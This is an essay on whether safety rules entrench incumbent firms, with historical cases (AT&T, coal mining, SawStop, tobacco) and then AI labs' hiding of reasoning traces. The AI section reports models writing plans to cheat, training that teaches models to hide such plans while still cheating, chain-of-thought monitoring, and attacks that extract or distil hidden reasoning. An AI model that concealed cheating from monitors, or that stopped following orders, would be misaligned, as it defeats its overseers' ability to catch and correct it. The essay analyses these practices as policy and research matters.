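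The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. Its maker complained to the FCC about AT&T's ban on the device in 1948, and the FCC ruled for AT&T seven years later. The FCC accepted that the cup did no physical harm to the telephone system, but thought it harmed the service by making the speaker's voice fainter and less clear. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). AT&T and its allies had said that customers who wanted privacy could cup a hand over the mouthpiece, and the judges pointed out that a hand would muffle the voice at least as much. Since AT&T accepted that effect from a hand, its objection was to a competitor's product.

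The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down AT&T's ban on connecting outside devices to its telephone network. The case concerned the Carterfone, which linked telephones to two-way radios. The commissioners held that the ban had been unlawful from the start because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, while AT&T's own connecting equipment was allowed. AT&T may not have known that the Carterfone was harmless, but the commissioners considered this irrelevant because the ban had never depended on harm. They invited AT&T to propose technical standards instead.

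AT&T instead required competitors' equipment, from late 1968, to connect through a protective box that AT&T supplied at the customer's expense. Litton, which sold office telephone systems, left the market in 1974 and sued. The jury found that AT&T had acted in bad faith and awarded about $92 million, which antitrust law tripled. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983).

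Litton pointed to two hotels in Atlanta with the same brand of switchboard. The hotel that leased its switchboard from AT&T needed no box, while the one that bought directly from the manufacturer had to have one. Litton also had AT&T's internal papers. In early 1968, before the box existed, an AT&T task force had concluded that such a device would be "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment. In 1972 another internal report recommended dropping the requirement because the company had "not been able to produce evidence of harm to anyone".

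AT&T had some grounds for requiring the box. A National Academy of Sciences report found that outside equipment could harm the network and that the box was an appropriate protection, and several state regulators backed it. AT&T also feared that if it certified competitors' products itself, they would sue it under antitrust law. The FCC had assumed that PhoneMate's battery-powered answering machine could do no harm, but according to History of Computer Communications, a design error meant that it could in some circumstances.

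The network therefore needed some protection, but not AT&T's box. In 1975 the FCC adopted certification standards that let any manufacturer connect equipment that met them. The rule requiring the box protected AT&T's business for almost ten years but seems to have prevented very little harm. Customers had long connected outside equipment without the box, and nobody could show that this had damaged the network.

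### Small coal mines and the 1969 act

The danger in American coal mining was beyond dispute. An explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in November 1968, and awareness was growing of black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. According to *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*, a history by the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, the law that followed was the toughest worker safety law of its time. It required four inspections a year in every underground mine and let inspectors close a mine when they found a life-threatening hazard.

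According to *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* (Henderson, 1976), the federal Bureau of Mines, the United Mine Workers union and the large mining companies lobbied for the coal mine safety law, as they had for a 1966 act that extended federal regulation to the smallest mines. Small non-union operators lobbied against both. Henderson, a doctoral student who thought the general case for regulating mine safety was weak, suspected that the union and the large companies wanted to get rid of cheap competitors.

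The details of the 1969 act fit that suspicion fairly well. Ventilation, emergency shelters and underground telephones cost more per miner in a small mine than in a large one. The director of the Bureau of Mines testified that large mines already had several ways in and out, so the requirement for two exits would mainly affect very small ones.

Henderson was most doubtful about the rule on electrical equipment. Mines that officials classed as free of gas had been allowed to use ordinary machinery, but the new act required nearly all of them to replace it with explosion-proof machinery as it wore out. These mines were on average a ninth the size of gassy ones. They had had 55 gas ignitions and explosions in 17 years, and the 11 that involved ordinary equipment injured 19 people and killed nobody.

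An Interior Department official replied, "We have just been lucky", which is a better answer than Henderson allows. If the chance of a deadly explosion in these mines had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 42% chance of going 17 years without one. The record shows that the danger was not very high, but it could still have been worth guarding against.

Small mines did disappear. In 1969 there were 3,450 underground bituminous mines (the main type), averaging 28 miners each. The table gives Henderson's figures for the next four years. He projected the "expected" death rates from the trend between 1940 and 1969.

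| Year | Mines | Miners per mine | Deaths per million hours: expected | Actual | Deaths per million tons: expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3,053 | 33 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 1971 | 2,268 | 48 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 1972 | 1,996 | 56 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 1973 | 1,737 | 64 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The number of mines halved in four years, although the number of miners rose from about 96,000 to 111,000. The 1969 act can't account for all of this, since the number of mines had already fallen by 45% between 1965 and 1969. Henderson attributes much of that earlier fall to the 1966 act. Later economists agree that the 1969 act forced out small mines. *Safety regulation and firm size* (Neumann and Nelson, 1982) found that safety regulation closed some of them. *Further Analysis of the Theory of Economic Regulation* (Fuess and Loewenstein,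 1990) blamed the type of standard. A mine can protect its workers from dust with masks or with engineering controls such as better ventilation, and large mines have an advantage in engineering.

### Whether the coal act saved lives

By 1973, miners' deaths per hour worked were less than half of what the earlier trend predicted. Henderson still concluded that the act had no effect on deaths, because he preferred to count deaths per ton of coal, and the improvement on that measure was too small to distinguish from chance. He preferred this measure because the act made miners spend time on compliance. If two hours of an eight-hour shift go to harmless paperwork and testing, deaths per hour fall by a quarter even though digging coal is as dangerous as before.

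The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain the whole fall in the death rate. Henderson estimated that the act cut output per worker by 4.9 tons a day, a little over a quarter of the output his trend implied for 1973. If all the lost time had been perfectly safe and nothing else had changed, the hourly death rate would have dropped from 1.05 to a little under 0.8. It actually dropped to 0.49. His figures also stop only three years after the act took effect.

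Studies covering longer periods are more favourable. Weeks and Fox (1983), in *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981*, found no decline in death rates among underground miners from 1950 to 1969 and a significant decline from 1970 to 1980. *Evaluating the impacts of the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act*, a statistical study of injuries and productivity, also concluded that the act reduced the rate of fatal injuries and probably the rate of non-fatal ones.

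Neumann and Nelson report that non-fatal accidents increased after 1970, which would offset some of the benefit. Part of that increase may reflect a change in counting. Henderson mentions that in April 1972 the Bureau of Mines began counting incidents it would previously have left out, so he didn't try to estimate the act's effect on non-fatal injuries.

He couldn't measure the effect on black lung either, because the disease takes years to develop. In the early 1970s, about a third of miners who had worked underground for more than 25 years had it. It became much less common after the dust limits took effect, according to *A Scourge Returns*, an article on the disease in Appalachia, although doctors began to see more severe cases again in the early 2000s. Any assessment of the act made in the mid-1970s therefore had to leave out what was probably one of its largest benefits.

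Small mines were also more dangerous. From 1950 to 1965, Henderson's figures put the hourly death rate in mines with fewer than ten workers at about two and a half times the rate in mines with 20 or more. A rule that closes such mines can save lives without making any mine safer. Suppose large mines have 1 death per million hours and small mines have 2.5, and that small mines account for a fifth of the hours. The average for the industry is

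0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3

If every small mine closes and its workers move to large ones, the average falls to 1, a reduction of 23%. In this example, the law protects both the miners and the large companies, and neither group could have gained without the other because both gains come from the same closures.

Henderson estimated that the 1969 act cost at least $434 million a year in 1976 prices, nearly all of it for extra labour. He also argued that the union used the weaker competition to get more from the mining companies. Its welfare fund had received 40 cents a ton since 1952, and by 1974 it received 80 cents.

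### Workplace and pollution rules in manufacturing

Showing whether safety rules usually work this way requires evidence from more than one industry. In *Predation through Regulation* (working paper 1985, final version 1987), Bartel and Thomas studied the rules of two federal agencies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), across most of American manufacturing from 1974 to 1978.

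Bartel and Thomas wanted to know which firms gained because a rule raised their competitors' costs more than their own. This may happen because the same rule is harder for some firms to meet, or because inspectors enforce it more strictly against some firms than others. They expected the advantage to go to firms that were large, unionised, or located in the Northeast and Midwest (the "Frostbelt"), partly because pollution rules were stricter for new plants and for plants in cleaner regions.

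To test this, they measured how heavily regulation fell on each industry, using OSHA fines and spending on pollution control. They then checked whether its effect on wages and profits varied with the size of the industry's plants, its unionisation and its location. They found that it did:

- **Wages:** regulation raised wages by 5.4% more in the industry most concentrated in the Frostbelt than it would have in one with no workers there.
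- **Profits and location:** the same comparison gave a difference of 8.7% in the return on assets.
- **Profits and unions:** the difference between the most unionised industry and one with no unions was 12.8%.

These figures compare opposite extremes, so they overstate what a typical winner gained. In an industry with average plants, unionisation and location, regulation still lowered profits. Large plants didn't reverse this by themselves. The advantage of size was weak, stopped growing at about 205 workers, and never turned the loss into a gain when the industry was average in other respects. (Bartel and Thomas regarded their profit data as poor and trusted the wage results more.)

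The finding does not fit well with the simple theory that big companies profit from regulation because they are big. In these data, unions and geography were stronger predictors of who gained than company size. *How Large Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation* points out that small plants might even benefit from pollution rules if inspectors visited them less often. But Bartel and Thomas found that OSHA inspected small plants more per worker for most of the 1970s, although the difference had nearly disappeared by 1978.

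Bartel and Thomas called the rules predatory but conceded that their argument was incomplete. They defined predation as harming consumers as well as competitors, and they did not try to weigh the benefits of cleaner air and safer work against the costs. That omission matters for the cotton-dust standard, which could have both affected competition and protected workers. Bartel and Thomas list it among the rules whose effects on competition outweighed their direct effects on firms. *Five Rules That Save Workers Lives*, a report by Public Citizen, which campaigns for such rules, credits the same standard with a 97% drop in brown lung, the disease that textile workers get from cotton dust.

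### Incumbents that came round to a rule

Some leading companies have come to support rules on their own products. DuPont, a chemical company, was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted controls for about a decade. It accepted the idea of an international limit in 1986, and in 1988, the year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, it promised to stop making the gases.

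Critics often treat DuPont's change of position on CFCs as a commercial decision. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many firms could make, while the substitutes were harder to develop and sold for more, which suited a company with DuPont's laboratories. But the evidence of danger had also become much stronger after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. A company responding to the science would have changed its position at about the same time as one responding to the market for substitutes. Whatever DuPont's reasons, the world has nearly stopped making CFCs and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

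In 2007 the toy company Mattel recalled millions of toys made in China, some because of lead paint. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that required independent laboratories to test children's products. Testing is largely a fixed cost for each type of toy, so large manufacturers pay less per toy. A $500 test adds a twentieth of a cent to the cost of each doll in a run of a million, and $25 to the cost of each wooden train in a run of 20. Small workshops that had never used lead paint protested that the law would put them out of business.

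In 2009 the regulator allowed Mattel to do the required tests in its own laboratories, provided managers could not interfere with the results. The law offered this option to any company that qualified, but small workshops had no laboratories. Mattel, whose failures had prompted the law, could therefore comply more easily than competitors that had done nothing wrong. Congress relaxed the testing rules for small makers in 2011, which suggests that the original burden on them had not been essential to getting lead out of toys.

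Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. It sold about half of the country's cigarettes, and its two largest competitors opposed the law. New tobacco products would need the agency's permission, while most existing ones could stay on sale, and limits on advertising do least damage to the best-known brand. Major health organisations also supported the law, so this was close to a pure example of what Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists", where some groups support a rule on principle and others because they profit from it. Fewer Americans smoke now than in 2009, but smoking was already declining, and taxes and electronic cigarettes have also played a part.

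Philip Morris and its competitors were visibly split over the law before it passed. The split was a good indication of who expected to gain, but not of whether the law would reduce smoking.

### SawStop's brake

Newcomers as well as incumbents can seek safety rules. Table saws injure tens of thousands of Americans a year and cut off thousands of fingers. Around 1999 the inventor Stephen Gass designed a saw that senses contact with skin and stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second. The large toolmakers declined to license the design. In 2003 Gass and his partners asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to require such brakes, and their company, SawStop, began selling its own saws the next year.

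SawStop's brake clearly prevents injuries. The company also held patents that competitors would have had to work around, and it went to court to stop Bosch from selling a rival system in the United States. A rule requiring the brake would have given SawStop either licence fees or a market without cheap saws. Other toolmakers opposed the rule for equally commercial reasons, since it would have made their products more expensive.

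In 2024 SawStop offered to give the public one of its most important patents if the rule took effect. This was a real concession, because it would have made the rule cheaper for competitors to meet. But SawStop would give up nothing unless the government first banned saws without a brake, and by then it would have had a 20-year head start in making saws with one. The Commission proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023 but never made it final, so American law still doesn't require the brake.

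### Airbags and seat belts

Volvo attached no such condition to the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin designed in 1959. The company let other carmakers use the patent without payment. Volvo probably gained some reputation for safety, but it gave up licence fees and an advantage over its competitors. It also gave them the means to make their cars as safe as its own, which meets the test suggested earlier for a company that wants its whole industry to be safer.

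Most large American carmakers fought mandatory airbags through the 1970s and much of the 1980s. In 1991, Congress required airbags in all new cars starting in the late 1990s, and the government estimates that they have saved tens of thousands of lives.

Carmakers had a commercial reason to oppose the airbag rule, because an airbag adds a similar cost to every car, whoever makes it. Defenders of the AI labs could cite that opposition, but it doesn't prove that incumbents generally dislike safety rules. It does show that companies' opposition is a poor guide to whether a rule is worthwhile, since the carmakers described airbags as expensive and unreliable and were very wrong about the benefit.

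### Why famous cases give no base rate

Economists and journalists write about AT&T and Philip Morris because somebody gained in a way that makes a good story. They have less reason to study a rule on ladder rungs that cost every manufacturer the same, so we can't use a list of well-known cases to estimate how often safety rules entrench incumbents.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a country has 1,000 safety rules, of which 100 entrench incumbents, and researchers write about 30% of those 100 and 2% of the other 900. The literature would then cover 30 rules that entrench incumbents and 18 that don't, so a reader would find entrenchment in 63% of the rules studied, when the true rate is 10%.

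Choosing well-known cases can also hide others. The internal papers on AT&T's box became public because Litton could afford a long lawsuit. A company that never opened because of the box would have had no means to sue. Airbags and seat belts are also famous, for the opposite reason, so adding them makes the list look balanced, but it still isn't representative.

Studies that cover a whole population of firms or laws avoid some of the bias in a list of famous cases. Bartel and Thomas didn't choose industries where they already knew somebody had gained, and the average industry in their data lost. Fishback (2005), in *The Irony of Reform*, asked whether large employers had subverted American workplace safety reform between 1869 and 1930. He looked at which laws states adopted, what those laws covered and how much states spent on enforcement, and his findings vary by industry. Neither study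 gives a rate that we could apply to AI, but both suggest a starting estimate well below the near-certainty that famous cases encourage.

### Which signatures worked in hindsight

Outsiders could see several signatures at the time of these disputes. We can now compare them with what came out later.

| Observable fact | Where it was informative | Where it was weak or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The company exempts its own equivalent product | AT&T's box | None of these cases |
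| Nobody can point to recorded harm | AT&T's box | CFCs before 1985 |
| The largest firms support the rule and small ones oppose it | Coal and tobacco, on who would gain | Coal, on whether the rule would protect anyone |
| The company changes sides when a substitute is in prospect | None of these cases | CFCs, because the science changed too |
| The company gives competitors the means to comply | Volvo | SawStop, because the offer depended on the rule |
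| Share prices rise as the rule advances | The 1969 coal act | The 1966 coal act |

The exemption for AT&T's own products has held up best as evidence. A switchboard poses the same danger to the network whoever sells it, so danger could not explain why one Atlanta hotel needed the box and the other didn't. Outsiders could see this without AT&T's internal papers. The FCC had made the same point about AT&T's connecting equipment in 1968, 15 years before the Litton case ended.

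A lack of recorded harm is much less reliable. It was a good sign with telephones because customers had used outside equipment for decades, so any danger had had plenty of time to appear. CFCs also did no measurable damage for decades, and then scientists found a hole in the ozone layer. The absence of harm counts for more when people have already done what the restriction forbids on a large scale and any damage would have shown quickly.

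Share prices give mixed evidence that large coal companies gained from safety laws. Henderson found that while Congress was considering the 1969 act, the shares of three coal companies did better than the rest of the market would suggest, which fits the view that large companies would gain. But while Congress was considering the 1966 act, which hit small mines even more directly, the shares of four coal companies fell, a result he called an enigma. With so few companies, unrelated news about any one of them could have produced either result.

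Internal documents were the best evidence of motive in any of these cases, but they came out too late to help. AT&T's task force described the redundant device in 1968, and a jury read that description more than a decade later, long after Litton had left the market. According to Litton, AT&T had also made a film of an imaginary antitrust trial that urged employees to destroy incriminating documents.

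## Hidden reasoning: does the restriction follow the risk or the competition?

In its September 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI listed competition as one of its reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning, alongside user experience and monitoring. It acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them partly by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers.

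These reasons would justify different restrictions. Raw reasoning is long and repetitive, so user experience is a good reason to show people a summary, but not to stop them from switching to the full text. Competitive advantage is a reason to keep the text from anyone who might train a model on it. Monitoring is the safety reason, but the argument from monitoring to hiding the reasoning takes several steps.

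### Why a lab might leave reasoning untrained

Reasoning models often write down their plans, even when they plan to cheat. OpenAI found that a model planning to subvert a task might write "Let's hack", and that a second model could read this and flag it. It also found that strongly penalising such admissions can teach a model to hide its plans and keep misbehaving.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and admits it in its reasoning on 90 of them. After training that penalises the admissions, it cheats on 80 tasks and admits it on 8. The number of flagged cases has fallen by 91%, but the cheating has fallen by only 20%. By reading the model's reasoning, the lab can now catch only 10% of the cheating, down from 90%.

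OpenAI therefore did not train o1's reasoning to follow its rules for answers, and did not want users to see the "unaligned" result.

Hiding the text from users is the weakest step, because a lab can leave reasoning untrained and still show it. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It didn't give the model's reasoning its usual character training, but it showed the text and encrypted only passages that touched on dangerous subjects such as weapons. OpenAI could have used a similar filter. Its system card for o1 reported a 0.06% rate of disallowed content in the summaries but gave no rate for the raw reasoning, so outsiders couldn't judge how much disallowed content the raw reasoning contained.

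Still, a company that shows raw reasoning has a reason to clean it up. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 with all of its reasoning visible. DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language because people found that easier to read, although this made the model perform slightly worse. In a later stage of training, DeepSeek also judged both the reasoning and the answers for harmlessness. OpenAI had argued against this kind of training, so its worry was reasonable.

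OpenAI has continued to invest in monitoring. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could shape their reasoning in arbitrary ways when asked, for example by using only lowercase letters or avoiding a particular word. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't disguise a plan in it either, though following a user's instruction is only a rough stand-in for concealing a plan. OpenAI also began to report these compliance rates in its system cards, and repeated its commitment not to train directly on the reasoning of its frontier models.

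This research is fairly good evidence that OpenAI believes in monitoring, since a company that only wanted to keep rivals out would not need the research. But that belief better explains why OpenAI avoids training the reasoning than why it hides the reasoning from customers.

### Customers and independent evaluators

The case for hiding reasoning from the public does not extend to independent evaluators. A lab might polish reasoning that millions of customers read, because customers complain and post screenshots. It has much less reason to do so for a few specialists bound by confidentiality, although it may want to impress them if they will publish a verdict. If only the lab's own staff can read the reasoning, everyone else has to trust them to report what they find.

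The commercial objection to letting evaluators read reasoning traces (records of the model's reasoning on particular tasks) is also weak. An evaluator might read thousands of traces, while the copying campaigns that labs complain about involve millions of exchanges.

A week after o1's release, the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter AI laws, published *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* (2024). The center accepted hiding the model's reasoning by default but wanted users to be able to opt in to seeing it by signing a waiver. It also complained that outside evaluators had too little time and access. One of them, METR, did not have enough time to put a confident upper limit on o1's ability to act autonomously.

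OpenAI has since become more open with evaluators. In 2025 it let METR read raw reasoning from GPT-5, and it worked with another evaluator, Apollo Research, on raw reasoning from its o3 model. A lab that believed in monitoring would do this, but so might a purely commercial one, since it gives up little by granting access. A refusal would be more informative, because neither a belief in monitoring nor a fear of copying would explain it well. The most likely explanation would be that the lab feared what the evaluators might find.

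OpenAI's treatment of curious users is harder to explain as a way to protect monitoring. According to the Center for AI Policy, some users told the news site Ars Technica that the company had threatened to ban them merely for mentioning o1's reasoning. A user who reads a model's reasoning doesn't train the model to disguise it. The threats make sense if OpenAI feared that people would copy the text.

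### What changed after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and anyone could download its weights and read its reasoning. Within five months, OpenAI was showing more of its models' reasoning, while Google and Anthropic were showing less.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI shows only a summary of o1's reasoning | Monitoring, user experience, competitive advantage |
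| February 2025 | OpenAI shows fuller summaries for o3-mini | Users wanted more detail |
| February 2025 | Anthropic shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning | Users' trust, research on alignment |
| May 2025 | Google replaces Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries | A clearer format |
| May 2025 | Anthropic summarises the longer reasoning of Claude 4 models | Length, preventing misuse |
| October and November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI announce stronger protection for hidden reasoning | Copies lack safeguards |

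OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning in February 2025 in response to competition. Eleven days after R1 came out, Sam Altman told users that OpenAI would soon show a more helpful and detailed version of the reasoning, and credited R1 with changing the company's view. Kevin Weil, then head of product, said that showing all of the reasoning would lead to competitive distillation. OpenAI released the fuller summaries on 6 February but still withheld the raw text, and had a model remove unsafe content and simplify difficult ideas before users saw the summaries.

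If the motive was monitoring, R1 should not have affected whether OpenAI showed the raw text, because another company's model doesn't change how OpenAI's models respond to training. If the motive was competitive, OpenAI should have shown more, because customers who wanted to see reasoning could now go elsewhere and anyone who wanted traces to train on could get them from R1. OpenAI gave customers more detail but kept the raw text hidden. The amount of detail followed the competition, but the decision about the raw text fits monitoring and Weil's worry about distillation equally well.

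A lab's loosening its summaries within three weeks of R1 is only modest evidence of a competitive motive, because a lab sincerely motivated by safety also wants to keep its customers. Suppose a competitively motivated lab would have done this with probability 0.6 and a safety-motivated lab with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which moves an observer from even odds to a 67% probability that the motive was competitive.

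Google and Anthropic moved in the other direction in the same week of May 2025. Google stopped showing developers Gemini's raw reasoning and gave them summaries instead, which it presented as a clearer format. Many developers complained that they could no longer work out why their software had failed. Two days after Google's change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which used a smaller model to condense long reasoning. Anthropic said only about 5% of cases needed this, and told customers who wanted the full text to contact its sales team.

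Meanwhile, outsiders had shown how much a model could learn from visible reasoning. A team led by Stanford researchers trained s1, a strong mathematics model, in 26 minutes on 16 chips, using 1,000 questions with Gemini's reasoning attached. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, prominent early research on reasoning also built on Gemini. Such results gave labs good reason to react, whether they feared competitors or dangerous copies.

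Anthropic released Opus 4 with new protections to keep it from helping with chemical and biological weapons, so by its own account the danger had increased. It judged that Sonnet 4 did not need those protections, but it summarised the reasoning of both models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already on sale, continued to show its reasoning in full. The restriction therefore followed the model's generation more closely than the danger Anthropic had assessed. This counts somewhat against a pure safety motive, though a company might also treat all its new models alike because that is simpler.

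### Copies without safeguards

By 2026 the labs were relying mainly on a different safety argument, about copying. They had complained about copying before they made this argument so prominent. In early 2025, as DeepSeek's R1 was becoming popular, OpenAI and Microsoft were banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

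Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, OpenAI disclosed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that outsiders had recovered some of its models' hidden reasoning.

These are the labs' own findings about their competitors, so they call for some caution. But David Sacks, who is otherwise quick to accuse the labs of self-interest, supported the charge. When R1 launched, he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. It is less clear how much the copying helped, which Interconnects treats as the central question.

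The safety argument is that a model's abilities are partly separate from its safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and the classifiers run around it. Someone who trains another model on its answers may therefore pick up much of the ability without these protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes this case on behalf of the large labs that fund the Forum. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that a copier can target specific skills by choosing what to ask. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese lab Zhipu targeted the cybersecurity abilities of leading American models in this way.

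The argument is plausible, but the danger depends on whether the copier adds its own safeguards. DeepSeek's failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index suggests that some copiers wouldn't add enough. But the labs' terms forbid customers to build competing models no matter how carefully they do it. OpenAI does let business customers distil its models on its own platform, as Engadget notes. There it can monitor what they make and charge them for it.

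The commercial stake is just as clear. In the same post, Anthropic says that distillation lets companies mimic frontier abilities for a fraction of the time and cost, and that it has helped overseas labs keep pace with American ones. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the leading companies' concern to growing competition between the United States and China.

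### How much a copier learns from the full text

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, supports the safety argument with an experiment. A model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model on the results, one using the full reasoning and the other using the summaries that customers see. Both copies got a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, before OpenAI tested them on finding and exploiting software flaws.

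The scores come from *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞. "Budget" in the table means how much the student could write while working on a problem.

| Test | Stage | Budget | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
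| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens (word fragments), the student with the full reasoning did better on both tests, but with a small budget, the student with the summaries did better on ExploitBench. A serious attacker would probably pay for the largest budget, so this exception only slightly weakens OpenAI's case.

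Hiding the reasoning reduces what a copier learns but doesn't prevent it. The size of the reduction depends on how well the student model would have scored without training on either the full reasoning or the summaries. If it would have scored 10% on ExploitBench, the full reasoning added 26 points and the summaries added 16.2, so hiding the reasoning removed 38% of the gain. If it would have scored 20%, hiding the reasoning removed 61% of the gain.

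The experiment is more useful for answering an objection about scope. The labs hide reasoning on every subject, although the dangers they describe arise mostly in a few, such as cybersecurity and biology. This looks like Kodak's attempt to justify a policy on thousands of parts with patents on 65 of them. But OpenAI's student model got better at attacking software after training on ordinary programming and defence. If skills transfer like this, a lab that hid only the reasoning about attacks would still help people learn to attack software. That is a good reason to hide reasoning about programming, but not about history or cooking.

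Anthropic ran a similar comparison on an ordinary programming test, SWE-bench Verified. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, as 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. That 8.6-point gap is close to the 9.8- and 7.8-point gaps in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Programming is also one of the main things customers pay these companies for. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to protect a dangerous skill and a profitable one by about the same amount, and neither experiment can show which of the two the company meant to protect.

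### What the defences cost

In its October post, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models try to extract hidden reasoning. Their average success rate at extracting the reasoning behind earlier answers in a conversation fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra as first released to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current answer, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

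The restriction also burdens legitimate developers. If their software shortens or rewrites earlier parts of a long conversation, they may have to change the software, or the model may lose its previous reasoning and have to redo it, which takes more time and money and can make the answers worse. Anthropic offers developers its own tool for condensing conversations (*Preserved thinking*), and OpenAI has a similar one. These tools reduce the inconvenience but make it harder for developers to move to another lab.

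Anthropic also told customers about the drawbacks. Its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. A developer who sends a million legitimate requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked and still be charged for them. OpenAI's post gives no rate for wrongly blocked requests, according to 日本時事新聞.

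Anthropic says that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of business from distillers, and that commercial incentives favour doing nothing because distillers pay. This might be a costly signal, but only if the lost revenue exceeded the commercial benefit of stopping the copies. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in $10 million. A lab that expected to lose more in sales to a copy of its model than it would earn from distillers would refuse their business for profit alone.

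Anthropic's claim about incentives could still be true, because a copy takes customers from every lab while only one lab gets the distiller's fees. Suppose a distiller pays Anthropic $50 million, and the resulting model costs five labs $40 million each in lost sales. Anthropic would make $10 million by keeping the distiller as a customer, so a refusal would show that it valued something else at more than $10 million. If the copy cost Anthropic $60 million, a refusal wouldn't show this, because refusing would also be the more profitable choice. Outsiders can't tell which case applies because they don't have these figures.

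### Traceability and billing

Hidden reasoning can also make AI less safe for its users. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following orders. An operator who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it does something destructive. OpenAI makes nearly the same argument for monitoring, except that the lab reads the reasoning instead of the customer.

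Customers still get summaries of the reasoning, and the labs run their own monitors, but these are weaker defences of the restriction than they seem. A summary may omit the line that mattered, and a lab's monitor is built to detect what the lab considers misbehaviour. It won't account for a particular business's rule against changing the payroll database on a Friday. Defenders of the labs can also reply that raw reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model is doing, which O'Shei accepts.

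A lab could let a customer write instructions for a monitor, run the monitor over the raw reasoning on the lab's computers, and send back only the alerts. This would give the customer the information it needs while revealing almost nothing to anyone trying to copy the model. Trade tribunals look for this kind of less restrictive alternative.

O'Shei's other complaint is that users pay for reasoning they can't see. Anthropic, for example, charges for the full reasoning, not the summary. At $25 per million tokens, a customer who reads a 500-token summary of 8,000 tokens of reasoning pays 20 cents for the reasoning. The summary alone would have cost just over one cent. The labs can fairly answer that the reasoning costs the same to compute whether or not anyone reads it. But the customer has to trust the lab's token count. An outside auditor could check the count without publishing the text,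 so the billing problem is a reason for audits more than for showing everyone the reasoning.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

A lab worried about dangerous copies should protect its most dangerous models most strictly. Anthropic partly does this by applying its new conversation rules to all accounts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, but only to accounts opened since 31 August for several older or smaller models. However, the strongest models are also the most valuable, so a lab worried about competition would probably do the same.

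Another of Anthropic's protections stops one account from reading reasoning created by another. It covers Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model, but not the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about two weeks earlier. Neither danger nor commercial value explains this difference very well. Anthropic may simply have started adding the protection to new models once the protection was ready.

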